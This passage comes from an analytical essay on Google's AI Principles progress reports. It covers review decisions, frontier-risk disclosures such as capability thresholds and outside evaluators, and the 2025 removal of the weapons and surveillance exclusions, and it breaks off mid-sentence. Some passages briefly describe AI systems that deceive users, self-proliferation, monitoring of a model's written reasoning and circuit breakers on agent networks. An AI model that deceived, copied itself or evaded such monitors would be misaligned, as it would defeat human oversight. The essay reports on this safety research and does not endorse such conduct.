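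By the end of 2023, Google was offering Imagen to customers of Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications. In that year's report, Google said it had weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation from photorealistic images of people against the benefit to small businesses and creators, who could make high-quality material cheaply. It then decided to make the technology available after strict testing and with safety filters.

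That explanation covers the danger of deepfakes, which had led to the limits on depicting people, but not the biases that had kept Imagen from the public. Google did not say that it had repeated the 2022 tests, or whether Imagen still favoured lighter skin. The model may well have improved, since Google was working on better ways to measure both image generators and skin tone, and customers may have received a newer version. Even so, Google withheld a model because of a specific fault and then offered it to customers without reporting a fix.

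Readers who want to know more have to look outside the annual reports. In February 2025, Google cited a model card for a later version, Imagen 3, as an example of how it now documents a model's risks and limits.

### Universal Dubbing

Universal Dubbing translates the speech in a video and alters the speaker's lip movements to match. The same technology can produce a convincing video of a person saying something they never said. In 2023, reviewers approved the project for research and education, with strict controls on access.

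They relied on a study with the University of Arizona. According to Google, it showed that non-native English speakers learned a language faster when they watched realistic, automatically dubbed videos. Google did not say how many students took part, how much faster they learned or what the researchers compared the videos with. Unlike the Imagen face test, which measured whether a safeguard worked, the Arizona study measured whether the product was useful, and a large benefit can justify accepting some risk but does not reduce it.

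The protection therefore depended on who could use the service. Google wrote that it was expanding Universal Dubbing and giving access only to authorised partners. It did not name the partners or say whether they also had to use the service for education. If the educational limit had lapsed, the study of language learners would no longer have been much reason to approve it.

### Seventeen decisions compared

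The table sorts 17 decisions from the editions up to 2023 by their first result. "Refused" means Google turned something down without setting a condition for reconsidering. "Paused" means Google held something back until it had dealt with a problem. "Restricted" projects went ahead with limits on their release or use, and "approved" ones became generally available, often with changes.

| Decision | Year | Result | Main consideration | Can outsiders check it? |
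|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition API | 2018 | Paused | Open technical and policy questions | Yes, from Cloud's product list |
| Text-to-speech paper | By mid-2019 | Restricted | Impersonation | Yes: paper public, code withheld |
| Cloud AI Hub | By mid-2019 | Approved | Harmful uploads | Partly: terms public, removals not |
| Gendered translations | By mid-2019 | Approved | Gender bias | Yes, by using Google Translate |
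| Creditworthiness product | 2019 | Refused | Bias by race and gender | Partly: no product, but reasoning private |
| Custom creditworthiness systems | 2020 | Paused | Bias by race and gender | Hardly, unless a contract comes to light |
| Face Match | By late 2020 | Approved | Intrusion and bias | Partly: settings visible, test results not |
| Celebrity Recognition | By late 2020 | Restricted | Surveillance | Yes, from the access rules and outside assessment |
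| Text-to-speech models | By late 2020 | Restricted | Deepfakes | Partly: no open release, but product safeguards harder to verify |
| Attacks on deepfake detectors | 2020 | Restricted | Help to forgers | Yes: paper public, model withheld |
| Large language models | 2021 | Restricted | None given | Partly: launches public, reviews not |
| Imagen | 2022 | Paused | Social bias | Yes, while Google withheld it |
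| Dynamic World | 2022 | Approved | Surveillance | Yes, the dataset is public |
| Vertex AI Vision | 2022 | Approved | Bias and privacy | Partly: features visible, test results not |
| Translated Wikipedia Biographies | By 2022 | Approved | Gender bias | Yes, the dataset and data card are public |
| Universal Dubbing | 2023 | Restricted | Deepfakes | Hardly, because Google did not name the partners |
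| Photorealistic images of people | 2023 | Approved | Deepfakes | Partly: images visible, test results not |

Only one of the 17 is an outright refusal, and the committee based even that decision on the limits of "today's technologies and data". The three pauses had vague conditions. Google did not say which questions it had to answer about facial recognition, how it would know that credit systems were fair enough, or how much bias it would tolerate in Imagen. This left it free to lift each pause when it chose.

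Google picked the cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers reach each result. But they show that the process sometimes changed what Google sold or published. The cases that are easiest to verify mostly concern research or public datasets, and the rejected credit deals, which presumably lost Google business, are among the hardest.

### Whether refusals stopped after 2022

Google refused or paused four of the table's 15 projects from 2022 or earlier, and neither of the two from 2023. That difference means little by itself, because if 11 in every 15 projects normally go ahead in some form, two in a row would do so more than half the time.

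The absence is more striking in the later reports. The February 2025 report includes case studies of AlphaFold 3 and Gemma, both of which Google released, and Google named no rejected project in the pages on governance and testing. Google reported no refusal, pause or overruling anywhere in the next year's report. That report does describe vetoes by an AI model, the User Alignment Critic, which blocks actions by Chrome's browsing agent that do not fit what the user asked for.

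Google's description of what reviewers can do also became milder. In 2020, Google wrote that executives could stop a project. In February 2025, it wrote that executives study the risks before "making a launch decision", which could presumably be a decision not to launch. By February 2026, it was describing a check on whether a product needed more safeguards.

One innocent explanation is that product teams may have been catching problems earlier and dropping bad ideas at the design stage, before a central committee had to refuse them. In 2022, Google matched its reviews to the stages of building an AI system, starting with the definition of the problem. In 2023, it was moving AI reviews into its general risk management, and some product areas had their own procedures.

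A 2023 case study fits this account. Lookout is an app that describes images to people who are blind or have low vision, and its developers had to decide whether it should mention a person's gender. That information could be useful, but the app might guess wrong. They chose to leave gender out of the captions and have the model give its best guess if the user asks. They tested this with blind and non-binary users, who found it useful and respectful. Google credited the choice to the product team and did not mention a decision by AI Principles reviewers.

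General rules may also have replaced some individual decisions. In 2023, Google described a company-wide policy on content its generative AI products must not produce, including hate speech and child sexual abuse material. With such a policy, reviewers don't need to decide the same question for each product.

Gradual launches offer another alternative to refusal. Google described testing a product first with employees, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small share of users or in a few countries. Under this system, a product that might have stayed unreleased in 2022 because it worried reviewers might instead spend longer in testing and never appear as a refusal.

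The shorter format of the last two reports is a less persuasive excuse for leaving out rejected projects. Google's February 2026 report has a page on flood forecasting and another on screening for eye disease, so Google had room to describe a rejected project too.

Commercial pressure could have had the same effect as any of these changes. Google was adding generative AI across its products in 2023, so each refusal would have cost Google more. The reports contain too little detail to tell these explanations apart. The move into product teams was probably real, because Google described it while it was happening. It could have made central refusals rarer, but it doesn't explain why Google stopped writing about refusals, since a product team's decision to abandon a launch would make just as good a case study.

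### Disagreement and mistakes

Google did not report executives overruling reviewers in any of the 17 cases. The council upheld Cloud's proposal on facial recognition, and Google described the reviewers' recommendations on text-to-speech without mentioning any disagreement. The different levels may usually have agreed, but the council exists to handle the hardest cases, and reasonable people often disagree about those. A single account of executives overturning a recommendation, in either direction, would show that they do more than confirm the recommendations they receive.

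Google also said little about disagreement among the reviewers. Cloud's committee on customer deals had to be unanimous, so one member could presumably block a contract, but Google did not say how often that happened. In the Imagen case, the only unhappy people it mentioned were employees who wanted fewer restrictions.

Google came closer to admitting internal conflict in the 2021 edition. It wrote that after "a prominent researcher left", it made its process for reviewing research publications more consistent and transparent and appointed personnel specialists to review certain sensitive departures. The changes suggest that something had gone wrong, but Google did not name the researcher or explain the dispute.

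The reports do describe some flaws in products already in use. Google Translate tended to make doctors male and nurses female before a correction that Google described in 2019. In 2021, Google launched DermAssist, a tool for understanding skin conditions, and admitted that it needed to learn more about how well the tool worked on the darkest and lightest skin. Translate was older than the review process, and the DermAssist problem was a gap in testing. Neither is a case of reviewers approving something that later caused harm.

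Much of the material in the Cloud AI Hub, Google's online repository of AI components, would come from outside the company. Google knew it would struggle to check everything, so it relied partly on users to identify trustworthy material and promised to remove anything problematic. The 2021 and 2022 progress reports do not mention what Google removed or whether the arrangement worked.

Google said its 2023 report included "tough lessons learned". The faults it described were mostly general weaknesses of generative AI, such as false statements and bias, and Google did not trace any of them to a review that had reached the wrong decision. In February 2025, Google wrote that it checks products after launch for risks it has failed to reduce, but its description of those checks gives no example of a risk Google found.

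## Measuring what the reports say about frontier risk

Judging by the reasons Google gave, none of the 17 review decisions it described up to 2023 depended on concerns about biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Its reviewers focused mostly on bias, surveillance and impersonation. Google's models have become far more capable since then, so readers of the newer reports need to know whether the company checks for frontier risk and what it finds.

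### Five things to look for

A simple method makes the editions comparable. Mark every passage about severe misuse, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, then note which of these it contains:

- a risk, meaning a particular severe harm;
- a test, meaning a statement that Google examined a named model for that harm;
- a result, meaning what the test found;
- a threshold, meaning the result that would make Google add safeguards or hold the model back;
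- a decision, meaning what Google did with the model.

Suppose a company reported that its new model had carried out three of ten simulated cyberattacks, that the company would have added safeguards if the model had carried out six, and that it had therefore released the model. This report would contain all five items, and readers could object that six was too high or that ten attacks were too few. Without the result or the threshold, they could not tell whether the decision followed from the test.

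The table excludes fraud and impersonation, attacks on an AI system itself, and the use of AI to defend computers. A looser definition of frontier risk would overstate how much the early editions cover it. For example, it would count Google's 2019 finding about synthetic voices, although voice deception is very different from a biological attack.

The entries for 2021 and 2022 cover the chapters on internal governance. The table also includes the May 2024 paper, although it is not one of the annual reports.

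| Document | Risk | Test | Result | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 edition | None | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 edition | None | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 edition | None | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 edition | None | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 edition | Cyberattack, manipulation; biosecurity in passing | Planned | None | None | None |
| May 2024 paper | Cyberattack, persuasion | None on a named model | None | None | None named |
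| February 2025 report | Biological and other weapons, cyberattack, self-proliferation, persuasion | AlphaFold 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemma | Gemma only, without figures | Mentioned for Gemma but not stated | All three released |
| February 2026 report | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, deceptive AI | Gemini 3 | Better protection against cyber misuse, without figures | CCLs explained in general terms | Released |

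The table covers only what Google disclosed, and Google may have run tests that it never mentioned. Over time, Google has named more risks and tested more models, but none of the entries includes a figure for how a model performed on a frontier-risk test.

### Fairness and privacy, 2019 to 2022

The main text of the first two editions contains nothing on frontier risk. In 2019, Google grouped most of its technical work under fairness, interpretability, and privacy and security. It used "security" to mean protecting AI systems and the data behind them, not protecting against dangerous uses of AI. For example, one tool let phones train a shared model without sending their data to a central server, and one paper examined how to test defences against inputs designed to fool a model.

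A year later, Google used much the same categories for its new papers. It came closest to discussing frontier risk in the report's introduction, where it asked whether to open-source an application that would make technology more accessible but carried a high risk of abuse. Its ethics training taught employees to consider physical, psychological, social and environmental harm. These types of harm are broad enough to include a catastrophe, but Google gave no example of one.

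This is a minor criticism, because the AI systems Google was reviewing at the time were so limited that a chapter on AI-assisted pathogens would have seemed out of place.

The omission is a little more noticeable by 2021, because worries about dangerous capabilities may have prompted the executives' unexplained ruling on large language models. The research Google highlighted that year dealt with badly managed training data, the environmental impact of large models, and accountability for datasets.

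In the 2022 edition, Google described the chief risks of AI as systems that do not work as intended and societal problems such as unfair bias. Its reviewers could in principle have applied their risk formula to a very unlikely disaster, but none of the case studies in the governance chapter covered one. They were about image generation, translation and skin tone.

### Extreme risks enter the series in 2023

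The first paragraph devoted to frontier risk appears on page 24 of the 2023 edition. In six sentences, Google warned that as general-purpose AI improved, it might gain the ability to cause extreme harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which examine what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which examine its potential to cause harmful outcomes. A developer needs both because a model that could plan a cyberattack might reliably refuse to, and a model inclined to deceive people might be too weak to do much damage.

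Google wrote that these evaluations were "likely to inform" decisions about training, deployment and security. It was describing a plan, and it did not say that it had evaluated any of its own models this way.

An earlier page in the same edition briefly covers cyber and biological risk. Google had begun to assess whether large models could help attackers develop cyber weapons. It was also studying the security benefits and risks of its largest Gemini model, which included "scoping new evaluation techniques" and joining the UK's Biosecurity Leadership Council. The passage's only reference to biological risk is this council membership, which is a minor step.

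On the same page, Google said it was "committed to reporting specific capabilities, limitations, risks, and mitigations" for its generative AI systems. It tried out a new document for this purpose, a "system card" for its chatbot Bard, which it printed as an eight-page appendix. The intended readers included auditors, policymakers and journalists.

The card lists no test for dangerous capabilities. The policies that guided the model's development covered child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment, among other things. For harmful text in general, Google reported that its safeguards had dealt with "a majority" of the cases it identified, which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. It also wrote that safety tests had to meet "launch goals" but did not disclose them.

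Google may have tested for more than the card shows. According to a note at the end, the company's overall safety strategy is highly confidential, and publishing it could put users at risk. Bard also ran on Gemini Pro rather than the more powerful Gemini Ultra, which Google was still giving to selected experts for early testing. The card is therefore weak evidence that Google ignored dangerous capabilities, but it also gives no reason to think Google had tested for them.

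### From "likely to inform" to "is being used"

In its May 2024 paper on its "lifecycle approach", Google wrote that the proposal for an early warning system, which would test general-purpose models for new dangers such as cyber threats, "is being used to inform decisions" about training, deployment and security. A few months earlier, in the 2023 edition, it had written only that evaluations of this kind were "likely" to inform such decisions.

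If this claim is true, Google must have started to consider dangerous capabilities when deciding how to train or release its models at some point between the two documents. But Google did not name any decision that the evaluations informed or any model that it evaluated, so an outsider can't tell whether the evaluations ever changed a plan.

Google also said that its researchers had studied how to reduce harm from persuasive AI and that it had given the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, access to some of its most capable systems. Another paper distinguished "development" evaluations from "assurance" evaluations, which apply at different stages of building a model. Google did not say which stage its early warning tests belonged to.

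The paper does not name the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which Google DeepMind first published in the same month. Google may have finished the paper before the framework was ready to announce. But anyone who used the paper as Google's account of responsible AI for 2024 would miss the company's main protocol for severe risk.

### The framework in forty words

The February 2025 report was the first annual edition after the FSF came out, so it was the natural place to explain the framework. Its entry on the framework, under "Policies and principles", is 40 words long. Google wrote there that the recently updated framework helped it prepare for risks from "more powerful future AI models". It added that the framework followed "Responsible Capability Scaling", an approach promoted in the UK under which developers plan safeguards before their models become dangerous enough to need them.

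The entry names no particular risk and does not mention Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so a reader would not learn from it that the framework has thresholds. Google also wrote about future models, which made the framework sound like a precaution for later, although the company was already testing current models for some of the same dangers.

On a later page, Google described one such test, an evaluation of Gemini 1.5 Pro before launch for "self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety harms, and persuasion". Self-proliferation is an AI system's ability to set up copies of itself without human help, which could make it very hard to shut down. It is the clearest example of loss of control in the series up to that point.

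The sentence names a model and several risks, but Google did not say whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could copy itself, how many hacking tasks it completed, or what score would have delayed the launch. The phrase "risks such as" makes it unclear whether Google also tested for biological weapons risks.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was also an old example. Google had already cited the model's published documentation in its May 2024 paper, and by February 2025 it was using Gemini 2.0. On the same page, Google praised Gemini 2.0's reasoning for making safety tests easier to automate, but it reported no frontier-risk test of that model.

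The report's other references to severe risk are mostly to research. Google listed biosecurity, cybersecurity and self-proliferation among the subjects its researchers studied. It had also investigated how government-backed attackers were trying to use AI, and whether any of this activity posed "novel risks". Google's answer to that question would be especially useful because it can see so much internet activity, but the report includes the study only in a list of publications and doesn't give its conclusion.

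### Gemma passes an unstated test

The February 2025 report contains only one finding on frontier risk, and it concerns Gemma, which outside developers can download. Google said Gemma's results were "within acceptable thresholds" on evaluations that included tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google used the same phrase for child safety, harmful content, unfair representation and the memorisation of training data. These are very different problems, and a single pass for all of them doesn't show how well the models did on each. Gemma might have been far from able to help with a weapon while only just meeting the standard on hateful content, or the reverse. Google also didn't say whether every model in the family had the same results.

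The missing threshold matters more for Gemma than it would for a chatbot on Google's own servers. If Google finds a problem with a hosted model, it can change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It cannot recall copies of Gemma from other people's computers, and a malicious developer could retrain a copy to answer dangerous questions it would otherwise refuse. Gemma's knowledge and capabilities are therefore at least as important as its refusals, and the thresholds for large-scale harm should reflect that, as perhaps they already do.

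Google's reassurance is still plausible. Google described the Gemma models as "lightweight", and small models are less likely than the largest ones to offer expert help with weapons. It also cited AILuminate, an outside benchmark that tests how chat models respond to malicious or vulnerable users. Google said a Gemma model achieved "strong" results but did not give its grade, although it praised the benchmark's clear grades elsewhere in the report.

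### Fifty experts on AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in May 2024, is a more specialised system that predicts the structure of molecules and how they interact. It can speed up drug discovery, but knowledge of how biological molecules behave might also help someone trying to make a dangerous one. AlphaFold 3 falls outside the strict definition of frontier risk because it is not a general-purpose model, but the possible harm is severe enough to count here. The case study is the fullest account of a biosecurity assessment in the series.

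Google consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields including DNA synthesis, virology and national security. It worked with them to identify the model's possible benefits and risks and to consider the likelihood and impact of each. It compared the model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and with other AI tools for biology. A council of senior employees with expertise in AI safety then reviewed the assessment and gave feedback.

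The comparison with existing resources was a sound part of the process. Almost any scientific tool could help a malicious person in some way, so the useful question is how much AlphaFold 3 adds to what that person could already get from a database or another model. If it adds little, withholding it would deprive scientists of a tool without making an attack much harder.

Google did not report what the comparison showed. It did not name any specific way someone might misuse the model, nor did it say how likely the experts thought misuse was or whether any of them objected to the release. The number of experts shows that Google sought a range of opinions, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the experts considered the model safe.

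The number consulted is slightly ambiguous. Google wrote that the consultations took place "over the course of AlphaFold's development", so some of the 50 may have advised on versions before AlphaFold 3.

The case study describes few safeguards, although its title refers to "addressing" the risks as well as identifying them. Scientists can use most of AlphaFold 3's capabilities for free through a Google website, or through open code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Google did not say whether it had withheld the remaining capabilities for safety reasons. It emphasised that it trained and stored the model on its own secure infrastructure, but this does not control copies that other people run.

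Google said it would track biosecurity risks through outside groups, including one it called "the U.K. National Threat Initiative". The link leads to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The error is minor, but it suggests that nobody who knew the field well checked the page closely before publication.

Google linked to a separate document on its approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3, but the case study itself describes a process well without reporting any findings.

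### Gemini 3 and the Critical Capability Levels

The February 2026 report gave frontier risk much more prominence. In the foreword, Google said the report focused in particular on "agentic and frontier risks". The first case study, on Gemini 3, properly explained the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), defining critical capability levels (CCLs) and giving three examples of the risks they cover: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

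This improves on the previous year's 40-word entry. A reader with no background could now understand that Google sets thresholds in advance and tests its models against them. Google also pointed to a separate report, published when it launched Gemini 3, on how it tested the model against the thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy.

Google did not say how the tests turned out. CCLs describe a model without safeguards, so a company could judge a model safe because it reached no CCL, or because it reached one and the company added strong enough safeguards. In the second case, safety depends entirely on the safeguards, and a single failure could be serious. "Safe to deploy" fits both cases, so a reader of the yearly report cannot tell which applied to Gemini 3.

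The only result that bears directly on severe misuse is that Gemini 3 showed gains in "protection against cyber misuse". Google gave no figure and did not say which earlier model it used for comparison. The gains also don't show whether Gemini 3 has reached any CCL, because CCLs are defined by capability. A model may refuse more hacking requests than its predecessor and still be much better at hacking when someone gets past the refusals.

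Google also called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and said it had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model. More evaluation is welcome but expected, since each new and more powerful model ought to receive more testing than the last.

### Outside evaluators

The February 2026 report names several organisations that examined Google's models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, received early access to Gemini 3. Google also obtained assessments from the independent evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and from others it did not name.

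Naming the organisations makes the claim easier to check, because any of them could deny having done the work. But Google did not say which risks each one examined, how long it had, or what it found. If Apollo Research had found a serious problem, the report would read exactly as it does now, whether or not Google had fixed the problem before launch.

In a later passage, Google made the stronger claim that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in the FSF. Testing whether a model can be manipulated or can carry out a cyberattack does not confirm that a company has followed its own procedures, because an evaluator could do the testing well without knowing anything about those procedures. Google quoted no evaluator who had confirmed that it followed the framework.

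### Who decides, and who advises

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it presumably approved Gemini 3. The yearly report does not name the forum's members or say what happens when a model reaches a CCL, such as whether the forum can approve the model itself or has to refer the case to someone more senior.

The more senior body in the report is the AGI Futures Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The council's members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. They consider long-term opportunities and risks, and make recommendations to the board and management.

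The council could be important because it brings the subject to the people with the most power over the company. If directors regularly discuss loss of control over AI, they will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them. But as described, the council has no power to stop a launch. Its members also belong to the two groups they advise, so it adds little independence.

Safety is only part of the council's work. Google listed technical safety and security among its topics, along with spreading the benefits of AI, supporting ambitious scientific projects and promoting agreement on standards. That range is reasonable for a board-level body, but Google did not report what the council recommended, how often it met or what changed because of its advice, and so has so far given no evidence of the council's influence.

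### Research on systems that do not exist yet

The reports discuss loss of control most fully in the research pages of the February 2026 edition. In April 2025, Google researchers published an approach to building AGI safely that assumes highly capable AI could arrive by 2030. They considered both people who use AI to attack critical infrastructure and AI systems that deceive their users. Possible remedies included filters that block access to dangerous capabilities and using AI to help people supervise other AI.

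In December 2025, other Google researchers considered whether AGI might emerge from a network of specialised agents, none of which could do everything alone. Testing each agent separately might then miss the danger. They recommended controls on the whole network, including "circuit breakers" that could presumably halt it if something went wrong. Google was also working with the UK AI Security Institute on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, which might reveal that it was planning something it should not do.

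This is serious work on problems that may become urgent, and it shows that Google's researchers do not dismiss the possibility of losing control. But it is limited evidence about Google's own products, because Google did not say which of these remedies it had adopted for Gemini 3 or any other model. Google also described a new method for evaluating AI's offensive cyber capabilities across every phase of an attack, but did not report any model's score.

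Self-proliferation, which Google said it had tested for in Gemini 1.5 Pro, does not appear in the 2026 report. Google may still have tested Gemini 3 for it, since the three risks in the case study are only examples.

### One risk from 2023 to 2026

Manipulation is the easiest risk to follow from one document to the next. In the 2023 edition, Google listed "strong manipulation skills" as an extreme risk that future models might pose. The May 2024 paper cited research on how persuasive AI might exploit people's cognitive biases. In February 2025, Google reported that it had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for persuasion. A year later, it announced a CCL for harmful manipulation and linked to the same persuasion research as one of the foundations for the CCL.

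Google's researchers identified a danger, studied how it worked and developed tests, and the company then set a threshold for action. This sequence is what a good safety process should look like from outside, and the four passages together are better evidence of real work than any one of them alone.

The reports do not show how manipulative the models are. Google did not say in February 2025 how persuasive Gemini 1.5 Pro was, or in February 2026 whether Gemini 3 was more so. The new CCL covers substantial manipulation, but Google did not explain what measurement would count as substantial. It also called the threshold a "research" CCL without explaining the term in the yearly report. The term may mean that the measure is still experimental, in which case reaching the threshold might not have the same consequences as reaching the others.

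### What Google left to the launch documents

The yearly report links to two Google documents that cover Gemini 3 Pro in more detail, a model card and an FSF report. According to Google, the FSF report documents how the company evaluated the model against the CCLs and why it deemed the model safe, while model cards provide essential information on how a model was made and what it is for.

A comparison shows how little of this reached the yearly report.

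| Question about Gemini 3 | Answer in the yearly report |
|---|---|
| Which severe risks did Google consider? | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation, as examples |
| How did it test for them? | Red teaming, safety reviews and outside assessments, without further detail |
| Did the model reach or approach a CCL? | No answer |
| What result would have counted as reaching one? | No answer |
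| Which safeguards did the decision depend on? | "Targeted mitigations", not identified |
| How uncertain were the tests? | No answer |
| Did Google release the model? | Yes |
| Why did it consider the release safe? | Left to the FSF report |

The yearly report therefore describes how the safety process begins and ends, but not what happens in between. Someone deciding whether to trust Gemini 3 with sensitive work would need that missing information and have to look for it in the launch documents.

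### Is it enough to call the yearly report a summary?

Google could reasonably reply that detailed results belong in documents about individual models. A yearly report covers many products and must be readable by non-specialists. A model card can be published with the model, when customers need it, instead of months later. Some details of dangerous capability tests might also help attackers, so a general report is a poor place to discuss them at length.

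This is a good reason to leave out the test questions, the scoring methods and most of the numbers, but a weaker reason to leave out the conclusions. Google could have said in one line whether Gemini 3 reached any of the Critical Capability Levels and, if so, which one. An ordinary reader would understand that more easily than the explanation of the framework that Google printed.

Elsewhere in the February 2026 report, Google wrote that flood forecasts had helped more than 3,250 households in Nigeria to evacuate and protect their belongings, that food insecurity had fallen by 90 per cent, and that an AI system for detecting eye disease had supported nearly a million screenings. These projects may deserve the attention, but Google was more willing to publish outcomes when the subject was the benefits of AI.

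The defence also depends on readers being able to find the detail. In 2026 Google linked directly to the FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro, as a good summary should. The previous year's sentence about testing Gemini 1.5 Pro linked to the model's product page, although Google had linked to the model's technical report in the May 2024 paper. Links also help only if the model documents are available when people need them, and Google's model cards have not always been.

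Some information fits only in a yearly report, such as how many models Google tested that year, how many came close to a CCL, and how often it delayed a release to add safeguards. Model documents do not give these totals. A table of the year's models and the highest CCL each had reached would probably take up half a page, and readers could compare it with the next year's.

If Google abandoned a model or kept it inside the company because of test results, the public would probably never see an FSF report on it, since those reports are published with launches. The annual report is the obvious place to record such a decision, as Google did in 2022 when it explained why it was withholding Imagen. Google has not yet reported withholding a model because of frontier risk.

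## Comparing editions after the principles and the format changed

A company's yearly reports on whether it keeps its own rules are comparable only if the rules stay the same. Suppose a company promises not to sell to casinos and reports five years without a breach. If it then drops the promise, it could sell to casinos in the sixth year and still report no breach. Readers of Google's reports have had this problem since February 2025, when the company rewrote the AI Principles and changed the progress report's layout.

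### The old and new principles

The 2018 text had seven objectives and listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. Its replacement, Google's *AI Principles*, has three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It explains the themes in eleven bullet points and does not list excluded applications.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
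|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Likely benefits should substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Nearly the same |
| Unfair bias | Avoid unjust effects, especially those related to race, gender, income and other listed characteristics | "Avoid unfair bias", with no characteristics listed |
| Safety | Cautious design, testing in constrained settings, monitoring | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards, plus safety research |
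| Accountability | Feedback, explanations, appeal, human control | Human oversight, due diligence, feedback |
| Privacy | Safeguards in the design, transparency and control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Science | Rigour, integrity, open inquiry | Scientific method, rapid iteration, open inquiry |
| Abusive uses | Limit harmful or abusive applications | No direct equivalent |
| Overall harm | Excluded, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Covered by the general test of benefits and risks |
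| Weapons | Excluded if injury is the principal purpose | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if the purpose contravenes them | Oversight to "align with" them |

Most of the objectives remain in a shorter form, with less detail for anyone who wants to hold Google to them. For example, Google no longer promises explanations or appeal. It had offered only "appropriate opportunities" for them in the old text, but a person whom an AI system had turned down for a loan could have cited that promise.

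The change on human rights is larger than it looks, because reviewers could use the old wording to refuse a project, and the new wording describes how to manage one that goes ahead.

In the longer text of the principles that Google printed in 2023, reviewers had to consider whether the company was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system, and whether the technology was unique or widely available. The new principles do not include these questions, though Google said in the blog post announcing the change that it would still take much the same questions into account.

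### Google's reasons

Google published that post on 4 February 2025 and gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Second, the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks that companies could share. Third, countries were competing for leadership in AI. Google believed democracies should win, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

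The first reason is a good reason to rewrite the objectives, because in 2018 a reviewer could often ask what an AI system was for, whereas a model like Gemini has thousands of uses. But that reason does little to explain why Google dropped the exclusion of weapons, since the exclusion arguably already allowed general-purpose tools.

Common standards are also a weak substitute for the exclusions. The NIST framework, which Google cited as the basis for its new report, helps a company organise its work on risk but does not list applications to refuse.

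The argument about competition is a clearer reason for Google to drop its exclusion on weapons than its exclusion on surveillance. Someone who thinks democracies need AI for their defence could reasonably want Google to help build it, but the surveillance exclusion already allowed any surveillance within internationally accepted norms.

Google had warned in 2023 that the list might change as it gained more experience. Google mentioned experience in the post but gave no example of a worthwhile project that the exclusions had stopped.

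### The objections

Google did not mention in the post that it had removed the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) identified the missing passage by comparing the web page with earlier screenshots. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent the blog post. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the removal came a few weeks after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show why Google removed the list.

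Some critics had worked with the old principles. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who spent five years putting them into practice at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone", VentureBeat reported. Losing the principles was more painful for such critics because of how they originated. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by a US privacy group, Google developed them in response to an outcry over Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense that the company then chose not to renew.

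Human rights groups objected within days. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a dangerous precedent and warned of mass surveillance and discrimination. BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* quotes Human Rights Watch's warning that AI can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions.

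Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) raises the objection most relevant to the progress reports, which is that Google's employees had been able to cite the old principles when they opposed a project. A published rule can be useful in this way even if outsiders never see it enforced. Human Rights Watch also admitted that outsiders could not be sure how far Google had followed the principles, and concluded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law.

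Several critics overstated what Google had given up. Human Rights Watch wrote that the company had ruled out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, and VentureBeat described an explicit ban on surveillance. Google's actual exclusion was narrower than either description.

The dispute returned in May 2026, when Fortune (2026) linked the missing pledge to employees' anger over a Pentagon AI contract. It quoted one complaint that Google had affirmed it "can’t veto usage". Without a public exclusion, critics must look for limits in individual contracts, whose terms are much harder for outsiders to see.

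### "Updated" principles

In the progress report released with the new principles, Google called them "updated" twice, in the foreword and the conclusion. It did not mention removing the exclusions, and the words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in the 17-page report. A year later, Google wrote that it had updated the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, again without saying what it had removed.

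"Updated" is accurate, but it could describe anything from a minor correction to the end of a seven-year-old commitment. Someone who read only the annual reports would find the exclusions on page 5 of the 2023 edition and no mention of them in the next one.

The February 2025 report refers to "prohibited uses", which are limits on what customers may do with Google's models. A reader might mistake these for the old list of exclusions, which limited what Google itself would design or deploy.

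The February 2025 report mainly covers 2024, when the old principles were still in force, but Google framed it around the new ones. So no annual edition explains how Google applied the old principles' exclusions in their last full year.

### Surveillance as an example

Surveillance is a good subject for measuring the loss because Google had explained in some detail how it meant to apply that exclusion. The 2022 edition described a draft test that Google's reviewers were trying out. Google had worked with Business for Social Responsibility, the nonprofit that assessed Celebrity Recognition, to identify four conditions for any acceptable surveillance technology: legitimacy (a proper aim), legality (a basis in law), necessity (being needed for that aim) and proportionality (intruding no more than the aim justifies).

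Reviewers then took three steps:

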